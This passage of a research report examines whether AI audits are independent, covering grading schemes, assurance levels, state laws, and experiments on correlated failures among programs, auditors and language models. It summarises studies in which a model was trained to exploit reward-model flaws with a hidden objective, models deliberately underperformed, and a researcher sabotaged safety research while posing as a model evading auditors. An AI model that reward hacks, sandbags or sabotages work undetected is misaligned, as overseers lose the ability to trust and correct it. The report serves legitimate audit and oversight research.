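| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | The AI system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the records to an outside witness |
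| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who can break the secure hardware that produced the records |

The top two grades for evidence depend on when somebody could tamper with it. At grade 2, the provider signs its records and gives an outside witness a short mathematical summary of them. If anyone changes a record later, it will no longer match the summary, but the provider could have invented the record before signing it. At grade 3, secure hardware creates the record and certifies which software was running, so an invented record can be detected unless the hardware has been compromised.

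None of these grades shows whether a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state its scope: whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the observer excluded and why. They would not let an auditor use a record without this statement to support conclusions about anything beyond what was observed.

The scales compare an auditor with the auditee, not with other auditors. Two teams could both score 3 on every scale while using the same test program and the same biologist. Applying the scheme to several teams would also require comparing each pair for shared appointers, tools and staff.

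### The weakest-link rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on three protections and give the whole audit the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for control, but if she uses the auditee's model and relies on the auditee's account of events, the audit scores 0. They reason that somebody who wants an undeserved favourable report has to defeat only one of the protections. A bribed auditor will sign a false report, an auditing AI with the auditee's blind spots will miss what the auditee missed, and altered records can support a false account.

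They tested the weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest of the three grades, on all 64 possible combinations of grades. For each combination, they used the common-shock model from the previous section to calculate how often an audit would find and report the kind of fault it was worst at detecting. Averaging the three grades overstated this rate for 92.2% of the combinations, while taking the lowest grade overstated it for 26.6%. This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't single out the weakest-link rule, because multiplying the three grades overstated the rate for only 15.6%. Multiplying did, however, understate it for more combinations than taking the lowest grade did (34.4% against 23.4%).

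Ghanem and Al-Bander's more basic reservation is that the rule assumes a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for evidence, which nobody has shown. If a committee split one level of a scale into two, some audits would get a different overall grade even though the audits themselves hadn't changed.

The overall grade can also hide large differences. The internal team with a different model and strong records, described in the previous section, has an overall grade of 1. So does a regulator's auditor with equally good tools but only ordinary provider logs. In their worst categories, the internal team finds about half of the faults and the regulator's auditor finds none. Ghanem and Al-Bander also found combinations that failed their provisional minimum for high-risk systems but did better than the minimum itself. They conclude that an auditor should always publish all three grades and that the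 overall grade is only a summary.

Their results also show why evidence deserves early attention. Starting from an audit graded 1 on every scale, they raised one grade at a time to 3. Improving how the auditor was appointed or using more distinct tools did not help detect the worst category of fault, because the auditor still had nothing to examine. Better evidence raised detection in that category from zero to 17.4%, with the values they chose. The model does not include false alarms, so more auditing always scores better, even where the extra findings would waste investigators' time.

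### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion. Each higher level requires the auditors to be more independent.

| Level | Who audits | Main rules on independence | What the auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One organisation or a small team, for weeks or a few months | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | Most of what the company tells them is true |
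| AAL-2, moderate | One or more accredited organisations, for months | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, published terms | The areas they sample are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several accredited auditors, over years | The money comes from someone other than the auditee, and an oversight body can inspect the audit | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
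| AAL-4, very high | Several independently selected teams, continuously | The teams have no shared dependencies, and a government probably takes part | Nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under its assumptions, an AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppy work and selective reporting of favourable results, but a company that sets out to conceal a training run may well succeed. An AAL-4 audit is meant to find even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a system with its safeguards removed.

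The assumption at AAL-3 is that one auditor is honest and competent, but she protects the public only if her findings reach someone who can act on them. A lead auditor who edits all the findings into one report can leave hers out. The oversight body partly guards against this, because it receives unredacted reports and can examine how the auditors did their work.

This matters even more at AAL-4, where Brundage and colleagues' requirements are somewhat unclear. Their summary calls for several teams with no shared dependencies, but their fuller description allows "one or more" lead auditors with a range of subcontractors. With only one lead auditor, all the teams would depend on that auditor's judgement. The teams would need to report separately to meet the summary's stricter requirement.

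The technology proposed for AAL-4 could create another shared dependency. It includes open-source software that records where data came from, and signed statements from chips. Engineers would check the software by mathematical proof, which can exclude many programming errors but cannot show that the specification was right. If every team relied on the same software and signatures, a flaw in either could mislead them all. The proposal also includes a different kind of check, in which inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.

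### Separate teams and separate mechanisms

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that use different mechanisms rather than different teams, which matters when the auditee has compromised one source of evidence. If a state altered its AI chips to leave a secret training run out of their logs, extra teams reading those logs would not help. A single team with a power meter might notice that the data centre had used more electricity than its declared work required.

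The technical layers have different weaknesses. Security features inside the chips could give verifiers the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but verifiers would have to trust the supplier or replace insecure chips. Both sides could inspect network taps before installing them, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Power meters and similar sensors could be added to existing chips. Verifiers would repeat part of the declared work and compare the total computing effort with the sensor readings, but they don't yet have reliable ways to detect code and data designed to fool these checks.

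The other layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are fairly simple and have precedents, while intelligence agencies may be able to work without the other state's consent. Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that a state could still evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. A verification system built soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people.

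Layers that are "largely independent" can also share weaknesses. Network taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a compromised computer could undermine both if verifiers used the same one. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on someone who knows about the violation and either reveals it or lies badly. If only a few loyal people know, both layers may fail, and so may any intelligence that relies on human sources. The product rule would therefore overstate the six layers' combined protection.

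Using several layers of verification does not protect against poor judgement by the team that interprets the evidence. A team that wants to avoid a diplomatic dispute might blame extra electricity use on a fault in the cooling system and dismiss a whistleblower as a disgruntled employee. A team appointed by someone else might read the same evidence differently. A verifier worried about both poor judgement and the failure of a layer would give each team access to several layers and ensure that the teams do not all depend on a single one.

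### What the law requires in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York, which already required large developers to publish and report safety information. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

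The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, this arrangement scores 2 for control. The audit provisions require only one auditor and do not require it to use different tools from the developer or any other auditor. They also set no cooling-off period and no limit on how often the developer may rehire the same firm.

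The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Developers must write, publish and follow such a framework, so an audit could show that a developer ignored its own procedure for assessing dangerous abilities. The act does not tell the auditor to repeat the developer's tests or run new ones. An auditor could therefore approve a developer that followed the rules even if its tests all missed the same fault.

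Some provisions would help an outsider look for shared dependencies. The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they examined, and the lead auditor must sign it. If a developer ever commissioned two audits, a reader could compare the lists. But the developer may redact the version it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity, and it may make the same redactions if the state requests the report. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read material on its premises.

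The act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, similarly objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His reply addresses the supply of auditors but not the missing standards. Without detailed standards, auditors may at least choose different methods, but they may also choose the easiest one, and the developer can consider that when choosing an auditor.

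### Licensing and other audit rules

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that California's governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, described it as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", under the direction of a state agency. Licensing or approving verifiers can keep out unqualified firms, but it does not by itself make the verifiers independent of one another. Ten approved firms might use the same test program, and a developer that needs only one of them can still look for the most lenient.

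A discussion draft of a federal law, released in June 2026, would go further. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, licenses the verifiers and sets the safety outcomes. The verifiers must examine models with their own tools and methods, and they report serious problems to the attorney general, who can go to court. This would separate a verifier's tools from the developer's, but not necessarily from another verifier's. Fathom leaves open whether there should be one verifier or a competitive market.

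The same comparison covers proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest on separation. Fathom has an interest in the outcome, because the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the California bill, but Brundage and colleagues also worry about companies choosing their own auditors. Fathom hopes that verifiers in a competitive market will compete to be thorough. It gives less weight to the risk that they may compete to be easy to satisfy, depending on who chooses them.

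Ghanem and Al-Bander examined the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Depending on the system, either the provider or an officially recognised outside organisation, called a notified body, checks compliance. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the outside assessment a 3 for control, which seems generous, because the act usually lets the provider choose the notified body. The act requires automatic logs but does not require protection that would reveal tampering. By their reading, the assessment rules cover neither shared technical components nor the integrity of evidence. Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, the main obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

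They found the same gap in other rules. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but defines independence only by the auditor's relationship with the company. British guidance from September 2026 advises public bodies to have AI systems tested by people outside the project team, but those people could follow the guidance and still use the same AI model as the team. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that an official record three numbers beside each such test, one for each of their scales. With several audit teams, the official would also need to record which appointers, tools and specialists the teams share.

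## Controlled experiments with separate teams and auditors

No published experiment appears to have compared audit teams that share nothing with audit teams that share an appointer, a tool or a source of evidence, but researchers have tested parts of the idea. Software engineers have measured how often separately written programs fail on the same input. AI researchers have planted faults and sent several auditors to look for them, and economists have changed who chooses and pays the auditors of factories. In these experiments the organisers knew the right answer or could measure it, so they could count how often a check failed. Other researchers have given many teams the same data without knowing the right answer, so their studies show less about how often checks fail.

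### Twenty-seven programs written to one specification

Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies that separately written programs will seldom fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for the same simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The organisers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email, so that a casual remark could not give one student a hint. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have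 removed the same faults from all of them.

The organisers then ran every program on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already handled several million test cases, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were very good, failing on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, while fewer than one would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

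Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, written in California, failed on all of them. Program 22, the least reliable program, failed ten times as often as program 20 but gave the right results on 287 of those 323 inputs. It would therefore have been a far more useful check on program 8 than program 20 would.

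A second program was still valuable on average. When one program failed, another chosen at random was right about 98% of the time. The counts that Knight and Leveson published imply these averages:

| Programs chosen at random | Inputs per million on which all of them fail | The same figure if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.09 | less than 0.000001 |

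These figures bear on Toeda's question of whether some faults would escape any number of auditors. Adding a third program cut the rate of joint failure by a factor of about twelve, and adding a fourth did so again. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, and there is no sign that the rate would stop falling as more programs were added. But the students shared little software beyond their compilers and a small function for comparing numbers. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect AI auditors to do worse than these programs, because auditors built on the same model share components from the start.

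### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They measured the angle at one point but forgot that either 0 or 180 degrees would indicate a line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

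Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of these programs. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but only eight inputs caused more than one of them to fail.

Conversely, programs with different faults could fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) returned to the 27 programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs could show up under the same conditions, because both programs were computing the same thing at that point. So to judge how well two audit teams complement each other, a regulator has to know which faults each team misses, not just compare the mistakes in their methods.

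Separate staff and experience did not prevent these common faults. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at two large research laboratories, made several of the same mistakes as others.

The experiment has limits as evidence about audits. The programmers were students, the programs ran to between 327 and 1,004 lines, and all of them solved the same problem. All 27 programmers worked from one specification that earlier users had corrected, so the results exclude failures caused by an unclear standard, which auditors of frontier AI would probably face. Nobody was trying to hide anything either. The experiment shows that people working separately make correlated honest mistakes, but the factor of ten was measured on these programs and can't be assumed to hold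 for audits.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had promoted the use of multiple program versions, and several of his former students did not accept Knight and Leveson's experiment as a fair test. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. The critics called the programming process "casual" and conjectured that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In the critics' own later experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance was identical.

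Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures and had never tested for independence. They also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the programs had little room to differ. This account comes only from Knight and Leveson, so it is a better guide to their reasons than to the critics' full case. In a separate experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics wrote 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, that group also found that failures were not independent.

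The two sides disagreed mainly about how much multiple versions help. In the original experiment, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. In the NASA experiment, the figures were 200 and 6,000. These are large improvements, but if the programs in the original experiment had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption did not hold for their problem, and expressly did not say that the method never works. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

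More testing may not find the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that test designers are prone to the same oversights as programmers. Planting faults to measure audit teams has the same problem, since the faults nobody thinks to plant may be the ones every team misses.

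Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems. The same objection would apply to a claim that several AI audits together make a miss almost impossible.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

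Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could discover an AI model's aim without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The language model learned to do whatever it believed would earn a high score, even when this made its answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

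Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing what the organisers had planted. Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not discover the objective.

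All three teams with full access succeeded, while the team with restricted access failed. Since three different teams succeeded, the result does not seem to have depended on one unusually talented team. But only one team had restricted access, and its members may have been less suited to the task or less lucky. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one in four chance that the team that failed was the restricted one.

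The training data may also have made the task easier than a real audit, because it contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A developer's real training data might not describe a hidden aim. The experiment cannot show how often separate teams miss the same thing, since the three comparable teams all succeeded. It suggests that adding teams with only public access, which most outside evaluators had in 2025, may be less useful than giving one team the weights and training data.

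Experiments like this depend on keeping the answer from the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes rules for a similar exercise, in which some models deliberately underperformed. The auditing team could not see how the organisers had trained the models, and its members had to report any suspected exposure to that information. They also could not base arguments on comparisons between the suspect models, because a real auditor might have only one model and the organisers' models might resemble each other in artificial ways. An experiment with several teams would need similar rules, or all the teams might find a fault through the same accidental clue.

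### Twenty-five auditors and sabotaged research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on joint misses. An expert carried out ten AI safety research projects honestly, then ran twelve sabotaged versions while playing the part of an AI system that wanted to corrupt the research without being caught.

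Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of the projects. In each audit, an auditor had 90 minutes to examine one project, including its code, results and activity logs, and judge whether the researcher had sabotaged it and how. Auditors could use AI systems and run their own experiments. The organisers assigned projects at random, and each project went to between three and six auditors.

The auditors did little better than guessing. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion rating about 59% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

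The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted faults. On average, auditors missed 74% of the faults in the project they were auditing. Sixteen of the 33 were missed by every auditor who examined the project. If each auditor had had the same independent chance of at least partly identifying each fault, only about eight would have been missed by everyone. This estimate is rough because the number of audits varied between projects, but it suggests that the auditors' misses were substantially correlated.

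In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one serious fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two serious faults. The auditors' agreement on the first fault would have looked like strong confirmation, and anyone relying on their reports would have corrected that fault and left the other two in place.

The experiment cannot separate two possible explanations for the joint misses. Some faults may have been harder to find than others. The organisers also gave all the auditors the same two AI-written audits of each project, which could have misled everyone if they overlooked a fault or pointed to the wrong part of the work. A future experiment could give half the auditors different AI-written audits, or none, and compare how often joint misses occur in each group.

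Additional auditors did help. Shenoy and colleagues gave one point for each fault an auditor fully identified and half a point for each one partially identified. A single audit earned 21.9% of the available points on average. Taking the better result from two audits raised this to 33.9%, compared with about 39% if the two audits had been independent. Using all the audits of a project raised it to 47.0%. The pooled scores assume that somebody reading the reports can tell which diagnoses are correct, which the experiment did not test.

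That assumption matters because the auditors raised many false alarms. At a 50% threshold of suspicion, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects but also 31% of the honest ones. If false alarms were independent, a regulator that acted whenever any one of three auditors raised an alarm would investigate about two-thirds of honest projects. Real sabotage is also likely to be rarer than in the experiment, where about half the projects contained it. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of flagged audits would concern real sabotage. A panel of audit teams therefore needs a way to check alarms, such as repeating the disputed part of the work, as well as a way to reduce misses.

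The results offer some support for combining different methods. One AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully identified two faults that no human auditor had found even in part, although it could not run experiments. However, one person created all the sabotage, knew the honest results beforehand and may have favoured certain tricks. Each auditor worked alone for an hour and a half, whereas a frontier AI audit might take a whole team months. The experiment is good evidence that several auditors can all miss the same deliberate fault, but its percentages may not apply to professional audit teams.

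### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have tested the same systems together, but not to find out whether the institutes' mistakes are independent. In a pilot described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members tested one model on two separate software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared their approaches. NIST, the US standards agency, also published an account, whose first lesson concerns small differences in method. The members debugged the code and analysed the results together. This is a sensible way to improve a test, but it removes much of the independence needed for an experiment on whether teams miss the same problems.

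A later exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) lists participants from countries including Singapore, Japan, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea. Only three members ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya got its access through the exercise and that the public record does not show how long it would last. A participant in that position may be unable to repeat or continue the test alone. The number of institutes in a joint test is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent checks.

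### Many teams with the same data

In other fields, researchers have kept teams apart and given them the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference between the two groups.

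The teams made different but defensible choices, such as which other player characteristics to take into account, where they used 21 different combinations. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about the answer readily explained the spread.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked each team to test nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably.

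These studies show that separate teams can judge independently even when they share all their evidence, but not how accurate the teams were, because nobody knew the right answers. If two conclusions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. In the football study, the conclusions did not strictly contradict each other, because a team that found no significant effect had not proved that there was none.

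Shared evidence can also make every team wrong in the same direction. The football records included ratings of each player's skin tone that people had made from photographs. If those ratings had been badly distorted, all 29 estimates could have been wrong, however widely they differed.

For a regulator, disagreement is mainly a reason to investigate further. But if reasonable methods can produce such different answers from the same data, a developer that chooses its own auditor may be able to get a favourable answer without asking anyone to lie.

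### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that addressed this problem, run over two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

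The regulator already certified auditors every two years, could strike them off for false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers identified 473 eligible factories and had placed about half of them, at random, in a reformed system. The reform had four parts:

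- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

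Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also commissioned re-checks at some factories in the ordinary system for comparison. In that group, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

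The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and removed nearly 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the reformed factories. Since these firms could report more honestly when their incentives changed, incompetence alone does not explain the false reports in the ordinary system.

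Pollution was also lower at the reformed factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very high readings at the ordinary factories increased the estimated difference, and limiting their effect reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

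### Why the Gujarat trial cannot isolate selection

Every factory in the reformed group had an assigned auditor, central payment and possible re-checks, so comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of these reforms. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few factories to test each reform separately. They also expected the reforms to depend on one another. An assigned auditor can still accept a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor who faces re-checks can still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose whom to hire.

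There is some evidence about the individual parts, though not from random assignment. Auditors at the reformed factories reported higher pollution from the beginning, and their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy payments began at the start of the second year. The re-checks may also have had an effect, because auditors whose work had recently been re-checked became more accurate at factories in the ordinary system too. Some of the overall improvement therefore probably came from accuracy pay and re-checks, and the trial did not measure how much was left over. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would need two groups with the same fees and re-checks, one in which factories chose their auditors and one in which somebody else did.

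The trial also did not test several audit teams appointed by different parties. One group of researchers assigned all the auditors, and each factory had only one auditor. A different organisation took the second measurement in each re-check, but the colleges used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors, so the re-checks could reveal an invented reading more easily than a flaw in the measurement method.

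Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI audits to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. The Gujarat experiment shows that certification and rotation may not be enough when the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. However, a second person can measure a factory's waste water within days and expect a similar result, while a judgement about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is much harder to re-check. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore have to be limited to claims with a measurable answer, such as how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests.

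There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than factories in Gujarat, so a trial could not compare hundreds of companies. It could instead randomly assign auditors to individual models or claims and have another team repeat a sample of the work. Auditors need time to learn how each developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in industries where starting with a new client is expensive.

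## Errors shared by AI audit tools, and systems that recognise tests

Audit teams that are appointed and staffed separately may still give much of their work to related AI models. A busy AI agent can produce far more log entries than people can read, so teams use models to pick out the suspicious ones. They may also use models to write test requests and grade the replies. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that audit departments already use AI agents to check all of an organisation's records instead of a sample.

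If the teams' models are related, they may all treat the same unusual command in a log as harmless, leave the same situation out of their tests or accept the same wrong answer. Most measurements of shared errors come from models that answer or grade questions, because researchers can compare the results with an answer key.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Accurate models often agree because they are usually right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The real pairs agreed 60% of the time.

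Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in another way. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

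A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to each of 1,000 items, and calculated the correlation between the models' errors, which is r in the earlier formulas. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model in a large pool got wrong.

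| Study | Models and tasks | Result | Result if errors were independent | Effect of a shared vendor | Effect of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first leaderboard | 71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases where both erred | 33% | 2 points higher | More accurate models coincided more |
| Kim and colleagues, second leaderboard | 349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer in 42% of such cases | 13% | 7 points higher | More accurate models coincided more |
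| Goel and colleagues | 130 models, two sets of multiple-choice questions | Similarity rose with accuracy | 0 | Excluded by comparing different developers | More accurate models were more alike |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 sentence pairs | Average error correlation of 0.39 | 0, or 0.06 after allowing for items that divided people | 0.05 higher | The best model from each family gave about 0.44 |
| Chen | 67 models, 330 maths problems | Every model wrong on 5.2% | Practically 0 | Pairwise correlation 0.02 to 0.07 higher, in a pool of 15 | Not separated, but the newest models shared the failures |

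Ghanem and Al-Bander's beta factor of 0.46 comes from Kohli's panel of nine judges, which gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

### Different vendors and better models

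A regulator that required each team to use a model from a different company would probably reduce shared errors only a little. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a firm called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives some likely reasons for such overlaps: companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base model, and check their work against the same tests.

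Using a different model does more to reduce shared failures than using a different vendor. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one model both failed on 90.0% of the missions that at least one of them failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association between failures in all six comparisons, but choosing one from another vendor had no detectable added benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that all twelve models it tested gained more from being combined with other models than with copies of themselves. Changing the programming language or the instructions helped comparatively little.

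Different models can make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten freely downloadable models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that model family, style of instruction and training seed did not explain their shared errors. A list of the teams' models can therefore reveal an obvious overlap but cannot show that the models fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors need to measure how the models behave and check those measurements against actual failures.

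Choosing tools by capability is harder, because more accurate models tend to give the same wrong answers when they fail. On the first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often on questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, slightly less than a shared company did. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency among models from different developers, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of it.

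Accuracy matters as well as difference when teams choose models, because two accurate models can miss fewer faults together than two weaker models whose errors are less correlated. If two models each miss 20% of faults with a correlation of 0.2, both miss the same 7.2% of faults. If two better models each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 5.5%. In the code experiment, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of its better member working alone.

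### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen's results bear on Toeda's question of whether some faults would escape any number of auditors. Chen used the correlations between pairs to predict how often all 67 models would fail on the same maths problem, assuming that problems range smoothly from easy to hard. Chen predicted 2.1% but observed 5.2%. The prediction was right for pools of two models and became too low as the pool grew, as one would expect if every model failed on certain problems.

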